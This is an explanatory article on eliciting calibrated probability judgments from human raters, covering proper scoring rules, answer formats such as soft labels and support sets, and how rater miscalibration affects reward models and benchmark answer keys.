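# Eliciting calibrated beliefs from human raters: payment rules, answer formats and their use in overseeing AI

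## What raters are asked to report, and what makes a report calibrated

Belief elicitation is the practice of asking people how probable they think each possible answer to a question is, usually with payments that make honest reporting the most profitable strategy. It developed in weather forecasting and experimental economics. It is also useful to AI developers, who depend on paid raters to label data, compare the outputs of AI systems or judge arguments. The usual rating form asks for one answer per item, so a rater who hesitates between two answers has to pick one, and people who use the data later can't see the rater's doubt.

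*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) describes two raters looking at a photograph of a spotted cat. One is sure that it is a cheetah or a leopard, and the other is sure that it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If the form allows only one choice, they may answer "leopard" and "jaguar", which leaves the requester (whoever commissions and pays for the labels) without a clear answer. If they can tick every animal they consider possible, only the cheetah appears on both lists. If each rater instead tosses a coin when forced to choose, both answer "cheetah" one time in four, neither does one time in four, and the rest of the time only one does, so the vote is tied. The two lists identify the animal every time, provided that the raters were right about what they ruled out.

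A rater's belief is the set of probabilities the rater privately assigns to the possible answers, and the report is what the rater submits. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) write *p* for the belief and *r* for the report. The requester sees only *r*, which can differ from *p* because the form doesn't let the rater express the belief in full or because a different report pays better.

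Forms also differ in how much of a rater's belief they collect. Suppose a rater gives the cheetah 60%, the leopard 40% and the jaguar nothing. A single-choice form collects the mode, which is the most probable answer (cheetah). A tick-all-that-apply form collects the support set, which is every answer with a probability above zero (cheetah and leopard). A form with a box for each probability collects the full distribution. A rater who was certain of the cheetah would report the same mode but a different support set. A rater who gave the cheetah 99% and the leopard 1% would report the same mode and the same support set.

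Hiring more raters does not necessarily recover the information lost when each rater can give only one answer. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the example of raters who are all 51% sure of one answer and 49% sure of another. They all submit the same answer, so the dataset shows unanimous agreement and no sign of their doubt. Collins and colleagues asked 248 people to label small photographs by naming the most probable category and optionally the runner-up, with a probability for each, and by marking the categories that were definitely wrong. They turned the replies into soft labels, which are probability distributions over the possible answers. About six raters per image gave labels similar to those that earlier researchers had built from the single choices of about 51 raters per image, and image classifiers trained on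 either set performed about equally well. Each reply took considerably longer, though, so the saving in money is smaller than the drop in the number of raters suggests.

Graded reports also help when the aim is to get the answer right. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, had 376 people rate the probability of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Individual ratings were on the correct side of 50% about 62% of the time. With ten ratings per claim, a majority vote was correct close to 70% of the time, and averaging the probabilities raised this to about 73%. This modest gain came from information the raters already had.

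### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

A probability for a single item is hard to mark right or wrong. If a rater reports a 70% chance that a cat is a cheetah, the cat still either is one or is not. But we can test many such probabilities together. As Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, we expect roughly 60 of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6 to happen. A rater is calibrated if about 70% of the reports they make at 70% turn out correct, and likewise at every other level.

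Suppose a rater judges 200 claims, each time choosing "true" or "false" and stating a probability that the choice is right. Once the answers are in, the record looks like this:

| Stated probability | Claims | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |

This rater is calibrated at 50% and 70%, but overconfident at 90%. Participants in the Stinson experiment were also overconfident on average. Sixty claims are enough to take the gap at 90% seriously, but ten would be too few. A perfectly calibrated rater who gives ten claims a 90% chance of being right will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

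Höltgen also defends a looser definition, which requires only that the stated probabilities over some set of items add up to the number of correct answers. In the table they add up to 144, against 135 correct answers, so the rater fails that test as well. If 29 of the answers given at 50% had been right instead of 20, the totals would have matched exactly, but the level-by-level check would still have shown that the reports at 50% were too low and those at 90% too high.

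Accuracy, unlike calibration, is the share of items on which the rater's favoured answer is correct, here 135 out of 200, or 67.5%. An accurate rater can be badly calibrated, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that a rater's reports are useful. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the second point with a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on half of the days. But the second forecaster only repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, which doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

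The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The perfect forecaster scores 0 and the constant one 0.25. Foster and Hart use a standard result that splits this score into two parts which add up to it exactly:

- the calibration score, the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency that actually followed it;
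- the refinement score, the average variance of outcomes among the days that received the same forecast, which is low when the forecaster has sorted wet days from dry ones.

The constant forecaster's score of 0.25 comes entirely from refinement. A forecaster who announces 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one separates the two perfectly, but the forecasts aren't extreme enough, so the whole score of 1/16 comes from calibration. This miscalibrated forecaster is far more useful than the calibrated one who always announces 50%, and the error is easy to correct afterwards by reading every 75% as 100% and every 25% as 0%. Relabelling can't improve the constant forecasts in this way, because they are the same for wet and dry days.

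The rater in the table has a Brier score of 0.218, barely better than the 0.219 they would have scored by making the same choices and reporting 67.5% confidence in each. Overconfidence in the 90% reports cancelled nearly all the benefit of knowing which answers were safer. Relabelling those reports as 75% lowers the score to 0.211.

Calibration alone is therefore a poor test of skill, and it can be gamed. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does. They advise judging experts by the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say forecasts should be as sharp as possible (concentrated on few outcomes) while staying calibrated, which is a reasonable target for raters too.

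### Payments that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and the true answer into a score or a payment. The obvious rule, which pays in proportion to the probability the rater gave to the true answer (a dollar for 100%, 70 cents for 70%), encourages raters to exaggerate their confidence. If a rater believes the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability 0.7 but reports *r*, the expected payment is 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.4*r*. This is highest at *r* = 1, so the rater does best by claiming certainty.

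A quadratic penalty fixes this. The rater receives a dollar minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the answer is "yes" and 1 − *r*² if it is "no". The same rater's expected payment is then 0.79 − (*r* − 0.7)², which is highest at *r* = 0.7.

| Report by a rater who believes 70% | Expected pay, proportional rule | Expected pay, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
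| 50% | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.58 | $0.79 |
| 100% | $0.70 | $0.70 |

A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the highest expected score whatever the rater believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, but the proportional rule is not proper, "despite its intuitive appeal", as Gneiting and Raftery remark of its general form. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956.

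Many requesters pay a flat bonus for each correct answer, a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. When raters report probabilities, this means paying the bonus if the answer they rated most likely is the true one. A rater who is 70% sure of an answer then expects 70% of the bonus on average, whether they report 51%, 70% or 100%. The payment gives them a reason to name the right favourite but no reason to be careful about the number, so Schlag and colleagues list it as a way of eliciting the mode. All these calculations assume that raters care only about the average payment and not about its riskiness, but real people often care about both.

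The wider term "incentive-compatible" describes any payment scheme under which raters maximise their expected payment by doing what the requester asks, whether that is reporting a probability, giving a support set or honestly answering "skip".

Every scheme so far needs the true answer, but requesters hire raters because they don't have all the answers. The usual solution is to include gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows. In the model used by Shah and colleagues, gold questions are mixed at random into a batch, and the requester computes the payment from them alone. Because raters cannot tell which questions are gold, they have the same reason to be honest on all of them. Some researchers use gold questions only to screen out inattentive raters, which is a weaker use because it does not reward a rater for honestly reporting 70% confidence.

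### Where the reports go in AI work

AI developers use rater reports as training labels, comparisons between two responses, answer keys for evaluations, and verdicts on arguments made by AI systems. In each use, a confident wrong report tends to do more damage than a hesitant wrong one, and the mathematics behind this is clearest for comparisons.

A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out the standard version. If *z* is the score of response A minus the score of response B, the model's probability that A is better is σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). With *c* as the label (1 for "A is better", 0 for "B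 is better"), training minimises

−[*c* log σ(*z*) + (1 − *c*) log(1 − σ(*z*))].

The slope of this loss is σ(*z*) − *c*. Suppose that B is better but the rater mistakenly picked A. With *c* = 1 the slope never reaches zero, so training on this label keeps widening the gap between A's score and B's without limit. If the rater had reported 60% for A, the label would widen the gap only until *z* ≈ 0.41, and would narrow it if *z* were higher. At the start, when the model has no preference, the slope is five times as steep for the confident mistake (0.5 against 0.1).

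The loss is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper, applied to the model instead of the rater. The model does best by outputting the probability expressed in the labels, so a model trained on labels that overstate certainty learns to overstate it too.

Correct labels on similar items can outweigh an isolated mistake. Mistakes become a problem when they cluster or when the model memorises them, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns. Its estimates of label noise in public preference datasets range from 1.4% to nearly 48%. A figure of 48% would make the labels nearly random, so it probably counts much honest disagreement as error. Fang and colleagues note that standard practice collapses split votes into one majority label, which erases disagreement, whether honest or mistaken.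 The errors then carry into the language model's later training, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) warns that rewards that are wrong with high confidence could badly misdirect it.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, isolated the effect of reducing raters' votes to a single majority label. They collected about six judgments per image on handwritten and computer-generated digits, then trained the same three small networks on either soft labels built from those judgments or the majority label. In the most capable network, on images that raters disagreed about, soft labels cut the divergence between the model's probabilities and the raters' from 1.66 to 0.67 for handwritten digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 for generated ones. Accuracy on those images rose by three to four points. Part of the drop in divergence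 comes from the choice of measure, because the models were scored against the same kind of soft label that the better ones were trained on. Recognizing digits is also a very different task from judging essays or code.

Human judges read AI systems' arguments for and against an answer, then state how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers use these judgments to decide whether an oversight method works, so a judge's overconfidence can distort their assessment of the method.

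Answer keys have a similar problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, they traced 18 of 22 such cases to a defective question or reference answer, three to the grading software and one to the model. On the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 the reviewers kept. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that developers copy such errors into later benchmarks, and that some faulty items are ambiguous, with no single defensible answer. A key that recorded a support set or a probability could have marked those items as doubtful from the start.

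These faults also distort payments whenever a requester draws gold questions from a bad key. Under the quadratic rule above, if the key has the answer to a yes-or-no question backwards, a rater who puts 95% on the right answer earns about 10 cents, while one who reports 50% earns 75 cents.

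## Choosing the question and the answer format

A scoring rule compares a report with the true answer, so a requester first has to decide whether the question has one. "Does this program pass its tests?" has a true answer. "Would a panel of three doctors approve this advice?" has one once the panel has voted, even if the panel is mistaken about the medicine. "Which of these two poems do you like better?" has no answer beyond the rater's own taste. A rater may hesitate, but nobody can show that they got it wrong, so calibration has no meaning here and no scoring rule applies.

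A small change of wording can turn a factual question, such as "Does this message contain an insult?", into a normative one, such as "Should we remove this message?" Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that raters label objects differently depending on which kind of question they face. A developer who wants a model to decide which messages to remove therefore can't safely collect labels for insults and apply the removal policy afterwards.

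### Answers with no preference behind them

Questions about AI outputs often mix fact and taste. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters' judgments train a reward model, express no preference at all. In PRISM, a public dataset of scores for AI replies, one rater saw the same exchange three times, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help. The rater scored the AI's reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

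Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which a PRISM rater scored the same reply twice, at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes (answers with no opinion behind them) and 14 as constructed preferences, which the rater assembles on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. In one case classed as a constructed preference, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could be read as balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings and depend on the researchers' reading of each case.

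The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a close paraphrase. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful.

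The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but this doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. A rater who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look consistent whatever the prompts contain, which could explain part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

Payment can't elicit a preference that the rater doesn't have. A requester can offer a "no opinion" option and repeat a few items later, some reworded, to see whether the answers stay the same. Repetition won't reveal that raters interpret a question differently if each applies their own interpretation consistently. The requester can address this by asking a narrower question than whether a response is "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third.

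### Turning a preference into a prediction

To make the question "Which reply do you prefer?" checkable, the requester can instead ask "Out of 100 raters, how many would prefer reply A?" and then put the original question to some of those raters. One randomly chosen rater's answer is enough to compute a payment. The requester records 1 if that person prefers A and 0 otherwise, then applies the quadratic rule from the previous section. A rater who expects 70 of the 100 to prefer A thinks there is a 70% chance of a 1, so an honest report of 70% again has the highest expected payment. The same approach works for predicting a single expert's judgment, as in "How likely is the senior reviewer to reject this answer?"

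However, the new question measures what raters expect other people to think rather than what they think themselves. A rater who likes B but expects most people to like A will report, say, 70% for A, and the data won't show that this rater disagrees. Asking for both the rater's own view and the prediction is safer. In the experiments of *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), some raters first gave their own view and then predicted how other participants would vote on the same question.

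Raters' predictions of how other people will answer also lean towards their own answers, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) recounts a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". About half said yes and predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who refused predicted 30%. Payment gives raters a reason to think harder about other people, but no information about what those people think.

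### One choice, with or without confidence

Once the requester has a question with an answer, they have to choose how much of the rater's belief to collect. A single choice is quickest. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues used single choices to build CIFAR-10H, the best-known set of pooled human labels (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). They had 2,571 people sort 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories, such as cat, truck and ship, which gave 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. If 40 of 51 people chose "cat", the image's soft label gave "cat" 78%. Raters were paid $1.50 for 200 images, so each answer cost 0.75 cents and all the answers for one image cost about 38 cents.

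Peterson and colleagues then trained eight kinds of image classifier on these soft labels and on ordinary single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on standard test images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar ones. They also made the classifiers much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

A single choice takes a rater little time. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports averages of 1.7 to 2.3 seconds per answer and 16.5 to 21.1 seconds for eleven answers about one object.

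The simplest addition is a confidence rating. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked raters to label whether a sentence follows from another sentence or from a picture, give a written reason and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. A score of 4 on that scale corresponds to no particular probability, so researchers must convert it to one before they can check its calibration. Asking for a percentage avoids this step and suits the payment rules for confidence levels covered in a later section.

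In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) had to convert confidence scores into probabilities. Raters had labelled 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and scored their confidence from 1 to 5, which the researchers read as probabilities from 60% to 100%. They measured the resulting classifiers with macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

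| Labels used for training | Macro-F1 on the vaccine tweets |
|---|---|
| Majority label, confidence ignored | 70.2 |
| Winning label after weighting votes by confidence | 73.1 |
| Soft label from choices and confidence | 73.7 |
| The same, plus second choices where raters were unsure | 74.5 |

Most of the improvement came from giving confident votes more weight, and the soft labels added less. The soft labels contributed more on a second dataset of 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, where the first three scores were 67.1, 69.0 and 71.1. The scores probably overstate the gains somewhat, because Wu and colleagues kept whichever of several conversion scales gave the best classifiers, and results varied widely between test runs.

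### Two answers with probabilities

The form that Collins and colleagues used, described in the previous section, collects a soft label from each rater. Raters give one or two likely categories with probabilities, and mark any categories they consider impossible. The instructions asked raters to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, so their answers mix their own beliefs with predictions about others.

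Collins and colleagues collected 6,200 replies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen because the CIFAR-10H raters had disagreed about them. Raters' first choice matched the official label 84% of the time, and one of their top two choices matched it 92% of the time. When raters saw an image again, only about 7% changed their first choice, and the others changed their probability by 6% on average.

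Replies like these leave some probability unassigned. Suppose a rater gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, and rules out six of the other eight categories. Collins and colleagues tried two ways to place the missing 10%:

- "uniform" ignores the ruled-out categories and gives each of the eight 1.25%;
- "clamp" gives 5% to each of the two categories that the rater left open.

Some raters assigned all 100% to their top two categories but didn't tick all the others as impossible. In the clamp version, Collins and colleagues took this to mean the raters still considered the unticked categories possible and reserved a small share for them. They then averaged the labels across raters.

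To test the labels, they trained three kinds of image classifier on about 7,000 images and varied the labels on only 900 of them. The table gives results on 3,000 other images with CIFAR-10H labels. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic loss from the previous section, averaged over the probabilities in each soft label. Lower is better in both columns.

| Labels on the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
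|---|---|---|
| One official label | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every category | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 raters | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Collins and colleagues, about 6 raters | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Even labels that contained no information about the images did as well on calibration as the two sets of human labels. Most of the 900 images were ambiguous, so removing the false certainty from their labels was enough to fix calibration. The human labels did better on cross-entropy, which also depends on which alternatives receive the probability.

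Label smoothing, a free alternative that needs no raters, also does well. It takes a small share of probability (here 5%) from the official label and spreads it evenly over all the categories. In a later comparison that trained on one randomly chosen rater's label at a time, smoothing had a lower calibration error than the Collins labels (0.175 against 0.184) but a higher, and so worse, cross-entropy (1.37 against 1.28).

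The median reply took 32 seconds, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H choice. At the $8 an hour that Collins and colleagues paid, that is about 7 cents per reply, or 43 cents per image with six raters. Fifty-one CIFAR-10H choices would cost about 20 cents at the same wage. Peterson and colleagues actually paid 38 cents, which is still slightly less than 43. The format therefore requires fewer raters, but it doesn't save money where raters are plentiful.

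Asking raters for more than a single choice makes more sense where raters are scarce, as with doctors or other specialists. When Collins and colleagues kept only one rater per image, classifiers trained on the richer replies did much better on images altered to fool them, with a loss of 12.6, compared with 19.2 for classifiers trained on single choices.

A shorter form might keep much of the benefit. Collins and colleagues simulated raters who name only their top two categories, and assigned 50% to each of the two. Cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full reply, while the estimated time fell from 32 to about 13 seconds. The time estimate assumes every part of the form takes equally long, which is doubtful because typing a probability is harder than clicking a button. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) also argues that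 people find it difficult to give exact probabilities and that the method may still need several raters. It proposes adding only one piece of information to each ordinary label.

Later work also found that requesters can get more from the quick format by storing every vote. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared training on averaged CIFAR-10H labels with training on individual votes, changing the vote used for each image as training went on. If a fraction *p*ₖ of raters chose category *k* and the model gives it probability *q*ₖ, the expected loss on a randomly drawn vote is −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ. This is also the loss on the averaged label, so both methods train the model toward the same target. With all the votes available, they performed equally well, with a loss of about 0.51, compared with 0.73 for majority labels. With only five votes per image, individual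 votes did slightly better than averages (about 0.56 against 0.59).

### Full distributions

Asking raters for a probability on every answer collects the most information about their beliefs, provided they can supply those probabilities. *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) tried this with photographs of 15 easily confused animals, including the cheetah, leopard and jaguar. Twenty student assistants set a slider for each animal and produced about 52,800 replies on 10,484 photographs. A slider at zero ruled an animal out, and the rest were scaled to total 100%. If a rater set cheetah to 100, leopard to 50 and every other animal to zero, the probabilities were 67% for cheetah and 33% for leopard.

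The answer that students rated most probable was correct about 67% of the time. Answers with higher stated probabilities were more often correct, but the students were overconfident when they stated high probabilities, which requesters can partly correct afterwards. Herde and colleagues then weighted votes by these probabilities and trained classifiers on seven subsets of the data. The weighting raised classifier accuracy on six of them. The gain was 9 points when they kept only the worst reply for each image, but only 0.8 points when they used all the replies. With one random reply per image, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Stated probabilities therefore seem to be most useful when many of the labels are wrong.

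The most direct comparison of formats found no advantage for full distributions. *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019) aimed to predict how a large group would distribute its answers. The study asked 1,960 crowdworkers how positive or negative the expressions on ambiguous faces were. Workers picked one label, ticked all plausible labels, ranked them, or divided 100 tokens among them. Half of the versions asked for the worker's own view and half for an estimate of other workers' answers.

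When Chung and colleagues measured disagreement within a crowd, asking workers to tick every label that others would choose worked best. It matched the accuracy of single choices with 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less total time. Dividing tokens among labels took longer and was less accurate, because workers put their tokens on too few labels. But ticks alone don't show a requester how sure one expert is, although payment rules for sets can encourage raters to leave out unlikely answers.

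Raters may also differ in how precisely they know the answer. In *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (2021), participants answered a question, such as how many electoral votes Donald Trump would win, in yes/no, multiple-choice and exact form, then indicated which form best matched their estimate. Converting exact answers into ranges mostly gave worse estimates than using the ranges chosen by people who preferred multiple choice, so participants who preferred a more precise format did not necessarily know more.

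### Free text

A written review can identify a fault that no form anticipated, but a requester can't put prose straight into a scoring rule. One shortcut is to have a language model grade each review against an expert's. This gives raters a reason to pad their reviews, since invented criticisms may raise the expected grade. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, use language models only to translate the text, and leave the scoring to a proper rule. They developed the method for courses in which students review one another's homework:

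1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of all submissions for an assignment and extracts a list of points, such as "the proof omits the base case".
2. For each submission, the model records whether the instructor's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. This also gives the point's base rate.
3. The model does the same for the student's review.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the two records point by point, treating a student's silence as a report of the base rate.

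Suppose that 20% of submissions omit the base case. One rule that Lu and colleagues describe, the V-shaped rule, would then pay as follows:

| Student's review | Base case missing | Base case present |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is missing | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says it is present | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't checked expects 0.5 from any of the three and so gains nothing by inventing a criticism, while one who has checked earns 0.7 on average.

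This rule correlates only weakly (0.29) with the grades instructors gave the reviews. Lu and colleagues therefore searched for the proper rule that best matched those grades, which in effect puts more weight on the points instructors care about. The correlation rose to 0.72 on 516 reviews from two algorithms courses.

The guarantee of honesty holds only if the language model misreads a student's position on a point no more than half the time. Students must also either know the answer to a point or know nothing beyond its base rate. In these courses they nearly always wrote as if they were in one of those two states, but if a rater writes "probably correct", the model drops the "probably" when it converts the text. Because the list of points comes from the instructor's reviews, a student who finds a fault that the instructor never mentioned earns nothing for it. Requesters who use free text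 to discover unexpected problems would need to reward those discoveries separately.

### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable format | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling many items with plenty of raters | One choice, with every vote stored | Hides each rater's own doubt |
| Giving more weight to surer raters | One choice plus a percentage | A stated 80% means different things from different raters |
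| Getting the most from a few specialists | Top two with probabilities, plus impossible answers | About 32 seconds per reply in the Collins experiment |
| Recording which answers remain possible | Tick every possible answer | No indication of which is likelier |
| Estimating how a large group would answer | Tick every answer that others would choose | Raters overestimate how many people agree with them |
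| Measuring one rater's doubt among a few similar answers | Full distribution | Slow, and impractical with hundreds of categories |
| Finding faults and reasons that no form lists | Free text | Needs translation before scoring, which drops degrees of belief |
| Learning the rater's own taste | Direct preference with a "no opinion" option and some repeated items | No true answer, so no scoring rule |

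## Choosing a payment rule for a single probability

Once a requester has a checkable question and a form that collects percentages, they need a rule that sets the rater's payment based on the report and the true answer. The quadratic rule from the first section is the most widely used, and two others are also common. Let *r*ᵢ be the probability the rater reports for answer *i*, and *j* the true answer.

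| Rule | Score when answer *j* is true | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (Brier) | 2*r*ⱼ − Σ *r*ᵢ² | −1 to 1 |
| Logarithmic | ln *r*ⱼ | −∞ to 0 |
| Spherical | *r*ⱼ / √(Σ *r*ᵢ²) | 0 to 1 |

Higher scores are better here, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that most recent papers write scores as penalties, so lower is better. All three rules are strictly proper and remain so if the requester multiplies the score by a positive number or adds a constant. For a yes-or-no question, halving the quadratic score and adding 0.5 gives the version used earlier, 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the answer is "yes" and 1 − *r*² if it is "no", where *r* is the reported probability of "yes".

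The proof that honesty pays under this version is short. If the rater believes "yes" with probability *p*, the expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and lowers the payment otherwise. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score has slope *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* < *p* and negative when *r* > *p*. Under the spherical rule, the expected score is the length of the belief, seen as a vector, times the cosine of the angle between belief and report. It is highest when the two vectors point the same way, which makes them equal because the probabilities in each add up to 1.

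The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the true answer, while the other two also depend on how the rater divided the rest among the wrong answers. Suppose the animal is a cheetah and a rater gave "cheetah" 60%. The quadratic score is 0.68 if the other 40% all went to "leopard", but 0.76 if it was split evenly between "leopard" and "jaguar".

### Where proper rules come from

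Every proper scoring rule can be treated as a menu of bets. Healy's lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, updated in 2026, start with three options: $100 if the answer is "yes", $100 if it is "no", or $75 either way. A rater who cares only about average pay bets on "yes" if they think its probability is above 75%, bets on "no" if they think it is below 25%, and otherwise takes the $75. The choice therefore places the rater's belief in one of three bands. Adding more bets makes the bands narrower, and a full scoring rule offers one bet for every possible report.

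Plotted against the belief *p*, the expected payment from each bet is a straight line. The rater picks whichever line is highest at their own belief, so the best achievable expected payment, *G*(*p*), follows the upper edge of all the lines. This edge is always convex, meaning it never bends downward. The rule is proper if the line for each report *r* touches the edge at *p* = *r*.

The result also works in reverse, as Gneiting and Raftery prove in a very general form: any convex function gives a proper rule, and a strictly convex one (with no straight stretches) gives a strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no question, a requester can pick such a function *G*, with slope *G*′, and pay

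- *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the answer is "yes";
- *G*(*r*) − *r* *G*′(*r*) if the answer is "no".

A rater who believes *p* but reports *r* ends up on the line that touches the curve at *r*. The expected loss is the gap between the curve and that line at *p*:

*G*(*p*) − [*G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*p* − *r*)].

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) and the gap is (*p* − *r*)². For the logarithmic rule, *G*(*p*) is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) and the gap is *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)]. This second gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

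### What a rater who believes 80% earns

To compare the two rules in money, suppose the logarithmic rule pays 1 + ¼ log₂ *r*ⱼ dollars. A rater who put 100% on the true answer then earns a dollar, and the payment falls by 25 cents each time that probability halves. Both rules pay 75 cents for a report of 50%. The rater in the table believes the answer is "yes" with probability 80%.

| Report | Quadratic: if "yes" | If "no" | Expected | Logarithmic: if "yes" | If "no" | Expected |
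|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.83 | $0.87 | $0.57 | $0.81 |
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.84 | $0.92 | $0.42 | $0.82 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.83 | $0.96 | $0.17 | $0.80 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.80 | $1.00 | −∞ | −∞ |

Under the quadratic rule, a report 10 points too high costs the same as one 10 points too low. Under the logarithmic rule, the report that is too high costs more (1.6 cents, against 0.9 cents for the one that is too low), and a report of 100% risks an unlimited loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

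The two rules can also rank raters differently. Suppose Ana puts 60% on the right answer every time, while Ben puts 99.9% on the right answer nine times out of ten and on the wrong one the tenth time. Ben has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.16), but Ana has the better average logarithmic loss (0.51 against 0.69); lower is better for both. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice has to depend on which errors matter most. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

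Requesters can rarely collect fines from raters, and never infinite ones, so payments have to stop at zero. In the table's logarithmic version, the payment turns negative when the rater gave the true answer a probability below 6.25%. If the requester pays nothing in those cases, the rule is no longer proper. A rater who is 90% sure expects 88 cents from an honest report and 90 cents from claiming certainty, because a wrong claim of certainty now pays zero instead of incurring an infinite fine. With this floor, anyone more than about 84% sure maximizes their expected payment by reporting 100%.

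Limiting the reports works better than limiting the payments. If the form accepts only 1% to 99%, the worst possible payment is −66 cents, and adding 67 cents to every payment keeps them all positive. Raters with beliefs inside that range still do best by reporting them honestly, and those with more extreme beliefs report the nearest limit. The rule therefore can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%, but this matters little in most rating work. The quadratic and spherical rules have a lowest possible score, so they need at most an added constant.

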